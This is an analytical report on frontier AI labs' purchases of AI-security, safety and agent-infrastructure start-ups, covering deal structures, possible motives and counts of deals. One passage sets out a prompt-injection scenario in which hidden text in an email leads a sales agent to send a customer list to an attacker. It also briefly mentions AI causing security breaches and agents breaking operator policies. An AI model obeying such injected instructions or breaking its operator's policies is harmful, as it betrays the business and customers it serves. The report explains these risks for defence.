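# Purchases of AI-safety and security start-ups by frontier AI labs: how common they are and what they show

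## What the labs buy and how the deals are made

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other large technology companies, they buy smaller ones, including some that make tools for testing, securing or running AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. On 9 March 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, a start-up whose software finds security weaknesses in AI applications during development. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run agents. It did not publish a price.

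OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could mean that Promptfoo had solved a hard problem in agent security or that OpenAI had become more serious about safety, or OpenAI may just have wanted the engineers. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) added a commercial motive, to convince business clients that agents are ready for high-stakes work. The announcement is consistent with all four explanations, so choosing between them takes other evidence. It makes sense to start with the kind of company the lab bought and the terms of the deal, including whether the lab keeps the product running or closes it and keeps only the engineers.

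### Safety, security and infrastructure

AI-safety start-ups study whether AI models behave as intended, for example by evaluating them or examining their internals. One of them, Goodfire, does interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026 for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but no sale followed.

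An AI-security start-up protects AI systems and their data from attack, or uses AI to find flaws in software. Promptfoo is one, and so is Opaque Systems, which Anthropic acquired in October 2026. Opaque works on confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the technology as a way for AI systems to use sensitive data while the hardware protects it. For example, a hospital could use rented servers to run a model over patient records without the servers' owner being able to read them.

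Agent infrastructure is the software that agents run on or act through, such as code runtimes, connectors to other programs and tools that let a model operate a computer. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the purchase of Bun, a runtime that executes JavaScript code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bun had been key to scaling the infrastructure behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A JavaScript runtime is not specific to safety, but Orrick's *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised Anthropic, describes the buyer as "a leading AI safety and research company". A reader who relies on that description could easily mistake an ordinary purchase of developer tools for a safety acquisition.

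These kinds overlap. OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's technology partly to catch prompt injections, which hide an attacker's instructions in material that an AI reads. It also wanted to catch agents that break their operator's policies, which is as much a safety problem as a security one because it can happen without an attacker. Neptune is harder to classify. When OpenAI (2025) announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company, it described software that researchers use to track experiments and monitor models during training. OpenAI presented the purchase both as research infrastructure and as a way to understand how models behave. But agents do not run on Neptune, and a company that makes an experiment tracker is a safety company only in a loose sense.

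It can also be hard to decide which buyers count as labs. Infosecurity Magazine's (2026) list of security deals for March 2026 includes both Promptfoo and Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud-security company. Google owns a frontier lab, but its cloud division bought Wiz. Including Wiz would greatly increase any total of the labs' spending on security.

### Why agents create a demand for security

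A chatbot can give a wrong or harmful answer, but a person usually decides whether to act on it. An agent can take many actions without that check. A company might, for example, let an agent read the sales team's email, look up customers in a database and issue refunds. An attacker could then email the team an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, written in white text on a white background so that a human reader won't see it. The model processes the email and its own instructions as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, the attacker gets the list without breaking into any system.

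One response is red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Before the agent goes into service, testers send it a large number of such messages and see which ones succeed. Software can automate much of this work, which matters because the results go out of date whenever somebody changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

Testing will miss some attacks, so the company also needs limits on access. An agent that cannot send mail outside the company cannot leak the customer list by email, even if an attacker has fooled it. For the same reason, it helps to give each agent only the data its task requires and to have a person approve large refunds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's platform, Frontier, as a way to help ensure that each agent has suitable guardrails and data access.

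Companies also need records of what their agents do. An agent may read a malicious email at its third step and issue a false refund at its fortieth. Without a log of what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned, nobody can trace the refund to the email, and the company has nothing to show an auditor.

OpenAI made much the same case when it announced the Promptfoo deal, writing that businesses need to test agents, detect risks before deployment and keep clear records. OpenAI sells the platform in question, so its account is also a sales pitch. Better evidence of a real need comes from The Information, which reported that OpenAI's staff scrambled in the summer of 2026 to understand how the company's own AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A lab with incidents like these has its own use for such tools, apart from its customers' needs. But OpenAI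 bought Promptfoo for a product it sells to businesses, and such a purchase is weak evidence about how carefully a lab handles its own models.

### Five forms of deal

Labs can get hold of a start-up's technology or people in several ways, and outright purchase is only one of them.

| Form | Who receives the money | Who holds the technology afterwards | What happens to staff | What happens to customers |
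|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | The start-up's shareholders | The buyer | Most join the buyer | The buyer takes over their contracts |
| Acqui-hire | Shareholders, and staff through new pay packages | The buyer, which may never use it | Those the buyer wants join it | They often lose the product |
| Licence-and-hire deal | The start-up, which can pass the licence fee on to shareholders | The start-up, while the buyer gains a right to use it | Founders and key staff leave for the buyer | They stay with a depleted company |
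| Minority investment | The start-up, in return for new shares | The start-up | They stay | They stay |
| Service contract | The start-up, as a fee | Usually the start-up, while the lab receives the results | They stay, though some may work inside the lab | They stay |

A full purchase normally begins with private talks, often between companies that already know each other. Neptune had been building tools with OpenAI before OpenAI bought it. The buyer then carries out due diligence, a confidential inspection of the start-up's code, finances, contracts and legal risks. If the buyer still wants the company, the two sides sign a definitive agreement, the binding contract that sets the price and the conditions of sale. The sale closes only after they meet those conditions, which can include approval from shareholders and, for deals above a certain size, from competition authorities. OpenAI announced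 its purchase of Promptfoo before the deal had closed, and Google completed its purchase of Wiz about a year after announcing it. At closing, the buyer pays the founders, investors and employees who own shares in cash, its own stock or both. If the buyer is a private company, the value of a payment in stock is uncertain because it depends on the current estimate of what that stock is worth.

When a lab buys a start-up, the start-up's customers get a new supplier without choosing it. Promptfoo's tools work with models from many providers, so a business that uses them to test a model from one of OpenAI's rivals will now depend on OpenAI. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* reported Promptfoo's assurances that the tools would remain open source and that the company would keep serving its customers and supporting a range of providers. The open-source licence partly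 backs these assurances because it lets people keep using the code Promptfoo has already published, but it does not oblige OpenAI to keep improving that code.

In law, an acqui-hire is often just a full purchase. It differs in motive, because the buyer mainly wants to employ the staff. That motive is hard to see on the day of the announcement, when every buyer praises the team. SiliconANGLE reported that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, talked about bringing in Bun's team and called Bun "exactly the kind of technical excellence we want to bring into Anthropic". But Claude Code also relied on Bun's software, so the praise does not show whether Anthropic mainly wanted the staff or the technology. Whether the product is still available some months later is a better clue, though a buyer that has closed it to outsiders may still be using the technology itself.

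In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft licensed Inflection AI's models and hired two of its founders and most of its staff, while Inflection carried on as a separate business. The buyer avoids taking on the start-up's debts and customer obligations, can move quickly, and may be exempt from some merger-reporting rules. The start-up's shareholders can still be paid well. Its customers, and any employees who were not hired, still have contracts with a company that has lost many of the people who built its product.

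A minority investment gives the lab a claim on the start-up's future value, and sometimes a board seat or a right to information, but not control. It does not necessarily prevent rival labs from approaching the start-up. Anthropic had already backed Goodfire when OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, held several conversations with the company in the summer of 2026.

A lab can also contract with a safety or security firm without buying it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work with its staff to probe its defences using its models. The same month Goodfire agreed to place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, mainly to produce findings for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

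A lab can also fund outside safety work without acquiring a company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour. Transluce will receive no payment, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an agreement with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation, under which both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

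### What becomes public

For most deals, the public record starts with an announcement and press coverage based on it. The announcement names the companies, gives the buyer's reasons, quotes one or two executives and outlines a plan for the product, but it often omits the price. Wiz is an exception, but Google's parent is a listed company whose shareholders would expect to be told about a $32 billion purchase.

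When the price is missing, press reports tend to give another figure instead. Security Boulevard cited the data firm PitchBook, which valued Promptfoo at $119 million after a $22 million funding round in 2025. That figure is an extrapolation from what investors paid for part of the company. At that valuation, $22 million buys about 18% of the shares (22 ÷ 119), so all the shares would be worth $119 million. The valuation doesn't show what OpenAI paid, which may have been well above $119 million or below it.

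Deals can also be announced months after they close. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Databricks, a data company that is not a frontier lab, completed its purchase of Antimatter in late 2025 but announced it only in March 2026. Antimatter works on authentication and authorisation for AI agents, so a count of agent-security deals taken in January 2026 would have missed it. Negotiations are even harder to observe and mostly become known through leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* cited unnamed people in reporting that OpenAI had begun discussing a purchase of Trail of Bits, which looks for and repairs security flaws in open-source software. The Information could not learn how large the deal might be.

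The documents that would tell outsiders the most about a deal normally stay private. The purchase contract would give the price and any promises about the product. The technical due diligence would record whether the buyer's engineers thought the code worked after seeing it. Retention pay, which employees receive only if they stay for a set time, would help show how far the buyer was paying for people. If most of the money depends on the engineers staying, the purchase looks much more like an acqui-hire.

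Recent outside assessments have come with disclosures about their terms, and the announcement of the Promptfoo purchase contained nothing comparable. Transluce has disclosed that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month project by a team of six and reports that OpenAI agreed to let the evaluators publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

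A stock-market listing would make some of the remaining details public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, begins the process of selling the company's shares to the public. Listed companies in the United States publish audited accounts. For an acquisition large enough to matter to investors, the accounts give the price and divide it between identifiable assets, such as technology and customer relationships, and a remainder called goodwill. Goodwill includes the value of a skilled team, so the division gives a rough hint of what the buyer thought it was getting. Smaller purchases can be combined into a single figure or left out, and a $119 million start-up could well be too small for Anthropic to list separately.

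## What a purchase could mean, in theory

The contract and the due diligence usually stay private, so outsiders have to infer a lab's reasons for a purchase from what they can see, which may include the price, what happens to the product, where the staff go and what they publish. There are at least seven possible explanations. More than one can be true of the same deal, but they have different implications, so later events can be evidence for some and against others.

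### Seven explanations

The most flattering explanation is that the start-up solved one part of a larger problem and the lab bought the solution. Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) described the version investors like to tell, in which a start-up became so important that Google's founders "just had to have it". This explanation is most plausible when the technology already works for customers. Opaque may fit, since Kovacs reported that it had turned its research on confidential computing into technology that runs in production AI systems. But the solution is narrow, because hardware that hides data from a server's owner does not stop an agent with legitimate access from sending the data to an attacker.

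Fortune also objected that many such deals are really about hiring engineers. For *Acqui-hiring* (2013), Coyle and Polsky interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers and buyers' representatives, and described many purchases in which the buyer had little interest in the start-up's projects. They asked why the buyer doesn't just hire the people it wants, since California law generally lets employees change jobs freely. Their main answer was that Silicon Valley companies fear informal sanctions if they poach a whole team. Tax law also makes a purchase cheaper than it looks.

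If a lab is buying a team, the price should rise with the number of engineers. Cooley GO's *Acqui-hire basics*, a law firm's guide last reviewed in January 2022, puts the going rate at a few hundred thousand to two million dollars per person, most of it in employees' pay packages. AI salaries have since risen so much that this range is no longer reliable. Heavybit's *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale*, an investor's account, compares what Meta paid for AI talent in 2025 to the pay of elite athletes. A lab may therefore be buying a team even when the price is very high.

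A lab may also want working tools sooner than it could build them. If its revenue is growing fast, a year's delay can cost more than the start-up. If the lab already relies on the start-up's tool, buying the start-up protects it against the start-up closing or neglecting the tool. In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, Willison (2026) thought Anthropic bought Bun mainly to ensure that "a crucial dependency stayed actively maintained". A lab that buys for these reasons is paying for finished software, which others might also have been able to build.

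The commercial explanation is that labs need security features to win business customers. Security Boulevard quoted Ashley of the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, who argued that large companies require red-teaming and compliance monitoring before agents touch their live systems. In this view, a vendor without these features faces slower sales, and the gap "closes through acquisition or it closes through lost deals". The Promptfoo announcement fits this explanation well, since the executive OpenAI quoted in it, Srinivas Narayanan, is its chief technology officer for business applications. A lab might also want to sell security as a separate product. The Information reported that OpenAI was trying to build a substantial cybersecurity business, and *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reported that model makers were pursuing large revenues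 from cyber-defence. In either case the technology has to satisfy customers, which is not the same as solving the underlying problem.

The fifth explanation is that the lab wants to keep a supplier from its rivals. Anthropic's purchase of Stainless is the obvious example. Stainless generates software development kits, the libraries that programmers use to connect their programs to an online service such as an AI model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google* reported that Anthropic would wind down all of Stainless's hosted products. *Anthropic weaponizes AI infrastructure with $300 million acquisition of startup Stainless* made the strongest claim, that the deal cut off Anthropic's fiercest rivals from a tool vital to them. But Anthropic had used Stainless for every official kit since the early days of its own service, so it also had an ordinary reason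 to buy the company.

The same motive can apply to people. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, modelled two competing firms that can each buy a start-up from an unrelated market. They showed that a firm may buy a team it can't use well, just so that its competitor doesn't get it. They call this talent hoarding. Some illustrative numbers show how it works:

- Two labs each earn 100, and a start-up earns 30 by itself.
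- The first lab has little use for the team. If it buys the start-up, its profit before paying for it rises only to 121, which is less than the 130 the two companies earned separately.
- If the second lab has a good use for the team and buys it, the first lab's profit falls to 64.

The first lab can buy the start-up for 30, which leaves the lab with 91. That is less than the 100 it would have if the rival made no good use of the team, but much more than the 64 it would have if the rival did. Buying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival would make good use of the team exceeds 25%. Benkert and colleagues expect such purchases mainly with young, little-known start-ups. When several firms know about the start-up and bid at once, the one with the best use for the team should be able to outbid the others.

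A lab might also buy a safety or security company to improve its reputation. Few people say this outright, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* comes close when it describes labs as "scrambling to prove" that businesses can use their technology safely, though that could equally describe a sales problem. Labs also have people other than customers to reassure. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that OpenAI was rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others. A deal's timing can count against this explanation. OpenAI announced the Promptfoo purchase in March 2026, so it can't have been a response to the security breaches of that summer.

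Finally, the start-up may have been failing and sold cheaply. Cooley GO warned that an acqui-hire often signals a distressed sale, that most of the companies involved had raised less than $5 million, and that investors in many of these deals lose money. Promptfoo had raised well over $5 million before its sale, so it doesn't fit that profile. Heavybit argues that the profile is out of date, because buyers now acqui-hire companies that are doing well.

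### What to look for afterwards

The table gives the observations that each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | Price | Product | Staff | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It solved a sub-problem | Well above the cost of the team or of a rebuilt product | The lab uses the technology in its own systems | Researchers stay on the same problem | Strong results before the sale, preferably with outside confirmation |
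| The lab wanted the team | Rises with the number of engineers | Often closes | They move to the lab's own projects | Their subjects change |
| The lab wanted tools sooner | About the cost of building them plus the value of the time saved | The lab keeps maintaining it | They keep working on it | Mostly software releases and manuals |
| The lab needed features for customers | Depends on the sales it expects | Becomes part of a business platform | They join product teams | Mostly product and compliance documents |
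| The lab wanted to keep it from rivals | More than the start-up adds to the lab's own profit | Rivals lose access | Some have little to do, and layoffs follow in a downturn | Public releases slow down |
| The lab wanted a reputation for safety | Small beside the lab's other spending | Gets little use after the announcement | They get prominent titles but few resources | Many statements, few technical results |
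| The start-up was failing | Below what investors put in | Closes soon | Only some receive offers | Often tail off before the sale |

A lab could have several reasons to close a start-up's product after buying the company, so the closure is weak evidence of why it made the purchase. Evidence that the lab uses the technology in its own systems is better, but it fits a purchase of ordinary tools just as well. To tell whether the lab bought something better than ordinary tools, one needs results from before the sale that competing products couldn't match.

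The purpose of a purchase can also change after it is announced. On the day OpenAI announced its purchase of Astral, which makes tools for the Python programming language, Willison wrote that he thought OpenAI wanted both the people and the product. But he noted from experience that such a deal can later become a talent-only one. He also noticed that neither company's announcement mentioned pyx, Astral's service for hosting software packages. Such an omission can be an early sign that the buyer doesn't want a product.

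### Why it is hard for a lab to know what it is buying

The first explanation assumes that the lab can recognise a solution when it sees one. Suppose a start-up has a new method of detecting prompt injections. The lab wants to know how the method works before paying for it. If the founders explain, the lab can build its own version instead of buying theirs. If they refuse, the lab has to guess what the method is worth.

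*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes this as a paradox in the demand for information. A buyer doesn't know the value of the information until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow suggested that the buyer might judge it by what similar information has been worth in the past. A lab that had tried ten disappointing injection detectors would then offer little for the eleventh, even if it worked. Arrow thought patents and other legal rights help only partly, because using an idea reveals some of it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

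The paradox is less severe than it sounds. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replied that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant, but is still uncertain whether the seller was able to obtain it and will disclose it reliably. A lab knows quite well what a dependable injection detector would be worth to it, and can test one without seeing the method by sending thousands of attacks through the start-up's service and counting how many get past. The lab would learn little from this test about attacks that nobody thought to include, which are where a security product is most likely to fail.

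A further problem is that sellers know more about the quality of their products than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, known as lemons, so all cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, which lowers what buyers will pay.

Akerlof's arithmetic applies to start-ups. Suppose their values to their owners are spread evenly between zero and $200 million, and each is worth 50% more to a lab. The lab can't tell them apart and offers $100 million. Only owners who value their companies at less than that accept, so the average company on sale is worth $50 million to its owners and $75 million to the lab, which would overpay by $25 million. If the lab offers $60 million, the companies it can buy are worth an average of $45 million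 to it. The lab loses on average at any price, so no sale takes place, even though every company is worth more to the lab than to its owners.

Real markets do better than this because buyers inspect what they buy and sellers find ways to vouch for it, such as the guarantees, brand names and licences that Akerlof mentioned. But *Acquiring Innovation under Information Frictions* (Celik, Tian and Wang, 2022), which fitted a model of takeovers to data on US-listed companies from 1980 to 2006, estimated that due diligence reveals only about 30% of what the target privately knows. It also found that buyers pay with more of their own shares when the target is more innovative, so the sellers bear some of the loss if the technology disappoints.

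A buyer can benefit when a target's quality is hard to see, if it knows more about the target than competing buyers do. In *Target information asymmetry and post-takeover performance*, Bergh, Powell and Zhao studied US acquisitions from 1990 to 2015. Their results supported the theory that buyers gain by obtaining private information about targets that are hard to value, and the relationship was stronger for innovative deals.

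An existing customer is well placed to have such information. In Akerlof's model, owners learn whether a car is good by driving it, much as a lab learns about a tool's quality by using it for years. Arrow's paradox also matters less, because the lab can see what the tool does for it without seeing how the tool works. Anthropic knew Stainless in this way before buying it. *Avoiding Lemons in M&A Deals* recommends forming an alliance or joint venture with a target to get better information about it.

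Using a product gives a buyer only some of the information it needs, since it doesn't reveal unpaid debts, messy code or an engineer who plans to leave. Even long use of a security product can mislead, because a customer who has suffered no breach may have had good protection or may not have faced a serious attack. So a purchase by a long-standing customer is decent evidence that the product is useful, but weaker evidence that it solves the security problem.

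### How far a purchase should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Imagine 1,000 start-ups that each say they have solved a problem in agent security. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of the start-ups, or 100, have really solved their problem, and that labs buy 15% of those but only 5% of the other 900. The labs then buy 15 start-ups that solved their problem and 45 that didn't. Of the 60 they buy, 15 had a solution, which is 25%. As a formula:

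P(solved, given purchase) = (0.10 × 0.15) ÷ (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.015 ÷ 0.060 = 25%

A purchase therefore substantially raises the probability that a start-up has a solution, from 10% to 25%, but three out of four purchased start-ups still lack one. If no lab buys a start-up, the probability falls only slightly, to about 9%, because 85 of the 940 start-ups that labs pass over have a solution.

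The strength of a purchase as evidence that the start-up solved the problem depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a purchase if it did divided by the probability if it didn't. In the example, the ratio is 3 (15 ÷ 5). Other inputs give quite different ratios.

| Solved before any news | Chance of purchase if solved | Chance of purchase if not | Solved, given a purchase | Solved, given no purchase |
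|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 25% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 6% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |

A purchase is almost no evidence that a start-up has solved its problem if labs buy start-ups at similar rates whether or not they have solved it. The other six explanations are all reasons to buy a company that hasn't solved its problem, so the more common they are, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1. A lab that is hiring as many security engineers as it can find might well buy 15% of each group. The starting probability matters too. If 1% of start-ups have solved the problem they claim to have solved, a purchase with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to only about 3%.

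Later observations can update the first result. Suppose the lab is using the technology in its own systems a year after the purchase, and that this happens in 80% of cases where the start-up had a solution and 40% where it didn't. The probability that the start-up had a solution then rises from 25% to 40%. It would rise further if the technology passed an independent test that a start-up without a solution would be very unlikely to pass.

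### "If they had solved it, a lab would have bought them"

In this argument, the absence of a purchase counts as evidence of failure. It holds only if labs buy nearly every start-up that succeeds, roughly as in the last row of the table. That requires a lab to recognise the solution, prefer owning the company to the alternatives, and agree on a price with owners who want to sell, and any of these can easily fail to happen.

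Arrow and Akerlof explain why a lab may not recognise a solution or may offer too little for it. Even a lab that recognises a solution may not need to buy the company that developed it. It can pay for the service, license the technology or hire some of the company's engineers. If the start-up has published its method or released its code, the lab may be able to use the idea for free. The inventors of an important idea may therefore find no buyer if it is easy to copy.

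The owners may also refuse to sell. A start-up with a real solution can expect to grow, raise money on good terms and sell to every lab. If one lab buys it, it may lose the others as customers. Even a company that a lab wants badly can stay independent, as Goodfire did after its talks with OpenAI. Competition law can also hinder a purchase. Dotan and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the US Department of Justice had turned its attention to Nvidia's acqui-hire of the chip start-up Groq, and such scrutiny could make a large buyer more cautious.

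There is also direct evidence that the most innovative companies aren't the most likely takeover targets. Celik and colleagues measured innovation by the number of a company's patents, how often other patents cited them, how original they were and how many ranked among the most cited. On each measure, the chance of a takeover rose with innovation up to somewhere between the 50th and 75th percentiles and then fell. Bids for more innovative companies were also less likely to go through. Their explanation is that innovative companies are worth more to their owners as independent businesses and are harder for buyers to value.

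The pattern may not hold in AI security, because two-year-old software start-ups differ from listed companies with patents, and their founders may be keener to sell. If it did hold, the fourth row of the table would be closer to the truth than the last row, and the absence of a purchase would very slightly raise the probability that a start-up had solved its problem.

A lack of offers is a much stronger sign against a product when several labs have tested it, can't copy it and know that the owners want to sell at a reasonable price. Outsiders rarely know that all of this is true.

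## How many such deals there have been

From January 2023 to early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic bought, or agreed to buy, at least 26 companies. Two of them, Promptfoo and Opaque, were AI-security start-ups. None was plainly an AI-safety start-up, although three made tools for evaluating or monitoring models. The true total is probably higher, because some deals never become public and the databases that track them are incomplete.

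### Published counts

The fullest published count comes from Crunchbase, which sells data on start-ups. *OpenAI's 2026 Acquisitions Approach 2025 Levels* (Pipeline Road, March 2026) cites Crunchbase's count of 17 purchases by OpenAI: one in 2023, two in 2024, eight in 2025 and six so far in 2026. Anthropic had made three, two of them in 2025.

In January, Storyboard18's *OpenAI acquires Convogo team in latest acqui-hire move* (2026) cited PitchBook, a rival of Crunchbase, in calling Convogo OpenAI's ninth acquisition in a year. Crunchbase's count is also nine if Convogo is added to its eight deals for 2025. Both counts could still be too low, because the two firms probably rely on the same announcements and press reports and would miss the same unannounced deals.

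SecurityWeek, a trade publication, counts sales of security companies instead. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, reported that it tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Of these, 13 (about 3%) involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. The AI company could be the buyer or the seller, so the 13 are not necessarily sales of AI-security start-ups. A small change in how SecurityWeek classifies companies could also produce the increase of five deals since 2024.

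### Purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic

The table lists companies that either lab bought or signed an agreement to buy, up to 5 December 2026. It includes group hires that were reported in the press or listed in the databases as purchases. It leaves out minority investments, licence-and-hire deals, purchases by affiliated companies, and talks that had not led to an announced agreement.

| Group | Announced | Buyer | Company | What it worked on |
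|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Security tests for AI applications |
| Security | October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque | Confidential computing |
| Safety, loosely | April 2025 | OpenAI | Context.ai | Evaluation and analytics for AI products |
| Safety, loosely | August 2025 | Anthropic | Humanloop | Evaluation and prompt management |
| Safety, loosely | December 2025 | OpenAI | Neptune | Tracking of training runs |
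| Agent infrastructure | October 2025 | OpenAI | Sky | AI interface for Mac computers |
| Agent infrastructure | December 2025 | Anthropic | Bun | JavaScript runtime |
| Agent infrastructure | February 2026 | OpenAI | OpenClaw | Open-source agent |
| Agent infrastructure | February 2026 | Anthropic | Vercept | Computer use |
| Agent infrastructure | March 2026 | OpenAI | Astral | Python tools |
| Agent infrastructure | May 2026 | Anthropic | Stainless | Software development kits |
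| Agent infrastructure | June 2026 | OpenAI | Ona | Environments for long-running agents |
| Agent infrastructure | November 2026 | OpenAI | Pierre | Code storage and review |
| Other | August 2023 | OpenAI | Global Illumination | Digital product design |
| Other | June 2024 | OpenAI | Rockset | Database search and analytics |
| Other | June 2024 | OpenAI | Multi | Screen sharing for teams |
| Other | May 2025 | OpenAI | io | Consumer hardware |
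| Other | July 2025 | OpenAI | Crossing Minds | Product recommendations |
| Other | September 2025 | OpenAI | Statsig | Product testing |
| Other | September 2025 | OpenAI | Alex | Coding assistant for Apple developers |
| Other | October 2025 | OpenAI | Roi | Personal finance |
| Other | January 2026 | OpenAI | Convogo | Business consulting software |
| Other | January 2026 | OpenAI | Torch Health | Medical records |
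| Other | January 2026 | OpenAI | Crixet | Editor for scientific papers |
| Other | April 2026 | Anthropic | Coefficient Bio | Biotechnology |
| Other | November 2026 | OpenAI | Odessia | Travel |

The dates are announcement dates, since companies often don't publicise when a deal closes. Some of the later deals may not have closed yet. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*, reported that the Ona purchase was subject to approval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reported the same of the Pierre purchase, and that the two companies would remain independent until the deal closed.

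Some of the classifications are debatable. Human programmers used Astral's and Pierre's tools long before agents did, but both companies are in the agent group because OpenAI bought them to improve Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI (2026) stated this purpose in the subheading of its Astral announcement, and OpenAI also noted that Codex users were already relying on Pierre's libraries. Vercept is easier to classify because Anthropic (2026) bought it to improve how Claude operates other programs. *OpenAI acquires Odessia, a travel startup built with AI agents* (Kervin, 2026) describes agents working in Odessia's customer support, legal and design functions, but the company is in the last group because it used agents to run a travel business and did not sell the software they run on.

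The safety classification is the weakest. Context.ai and Humanloop helped businesses evaluate their AI products' answers, but mostly for quality, not danger. A strict reader would move all three companies in the safety group to "other", leaving no safety purchases.

### Other buyers

Deals by Google, Meta and Microsoft are harder to count because each owns a lab but also buys companies for its cloud, advertising or hardware businesses, and the announcement doesn't always make clear which part of the company the deal was for. These examples are not a full list.

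| Buyer | Company | Date | What it worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Wiz | Closed March 2026 | Cloud security |
| Meta | PlayAI | July 2025 | Synthetic voices |
| Meta | Limitless | December 2025 | Wearable AI devices |
| xAI | Hotshot | March 2025 | Video generation |
| Mistral | Emmi AI | May 2026 | Physics models for engineering |
| Cohere | Reliant AI | May 2026 | Pharmaceutical research |

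The last two rows come from a machine-written news summary, PulseAugur's *Anthropic, Mistral, and Cohere announce strategic AI acquisitions*. Microsoft's best-known AI deal of the period, with Inflection, does not meet the inclusion rule because Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired staff from it instead of buying the company.

Wiz is the only security company here. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google Cloud bought it to help businesses secure systems on any cloud or AI platform, a much broader aim than protecting Google's own models. For these reasons, the rates below use only OpenAI and Anthropic.

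### Reported talks

Press reports of negotiations belong in a separate list, because many negotiations fail.

| Buyer | Company | Reported price | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Windsurf, AI coding tools | $3 billion | Collapsed in July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, interpretability | More than $5 billion | No sale followed |
| Anthropic | Decart, AI infrastructure | About $6 billion | In talks, August 2026 |
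| OpenAI | Trail of Bits, software security | Unknown | Early talks, October 2026 |

The Decart figure comes from *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026), which describes the deal as potentially Anthropic's largest. The Information reported the talks with Trail of Bits.

If the talks with Goodfire and Trail of Bits led to purchases, the labs would have bought four security or safety companies out of 28, twice as many as they have so far. Goodfire would also be the first clear safety purchase, at a price far above any reported for Promptfoo.

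### The share of purchases that went on security and safety

Of the 26 purchases, two (8%) were of security companies. Including the three evaluation and monitoring companies raises the share to 19%. Another eight (31%) were of agent infrastructure companies, and the remaining 13 had little to do with agents or safety. So a lab that buys a company probably wants a product, a team or a tool for developers.

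Both security purchases came in 2026, when the labs bought 13 companies. They made up 15% of that year's purchases, compared with zero in the previous three years. The increase might be the start of a trend, since the labs were selling agents to more businesses, but it could equally be chance. With only 13 purchases, one more or one fewer security deal would change the share by several percentage points.

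The total is also incomplete. OpenAI announced six purchases in the first 11 weeks of 2026, but the table has only three from the following 37 weeks. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would have made about 20 in that time. It may have slowed down, but it seems more likely that some later purchases are missing. If the table is missing 17 purchases and none was of a security company, security companies' share of purchases since 2023 falls from 8% to 5% (2 ÷ 43). If two of the 17 were security companies, the share rises to 9% (4 ÷ 43). Missing deals therefore make the share quite uncertain, but many security purchases would have to have gone unnoticed for them to be a large part of what labs buy.

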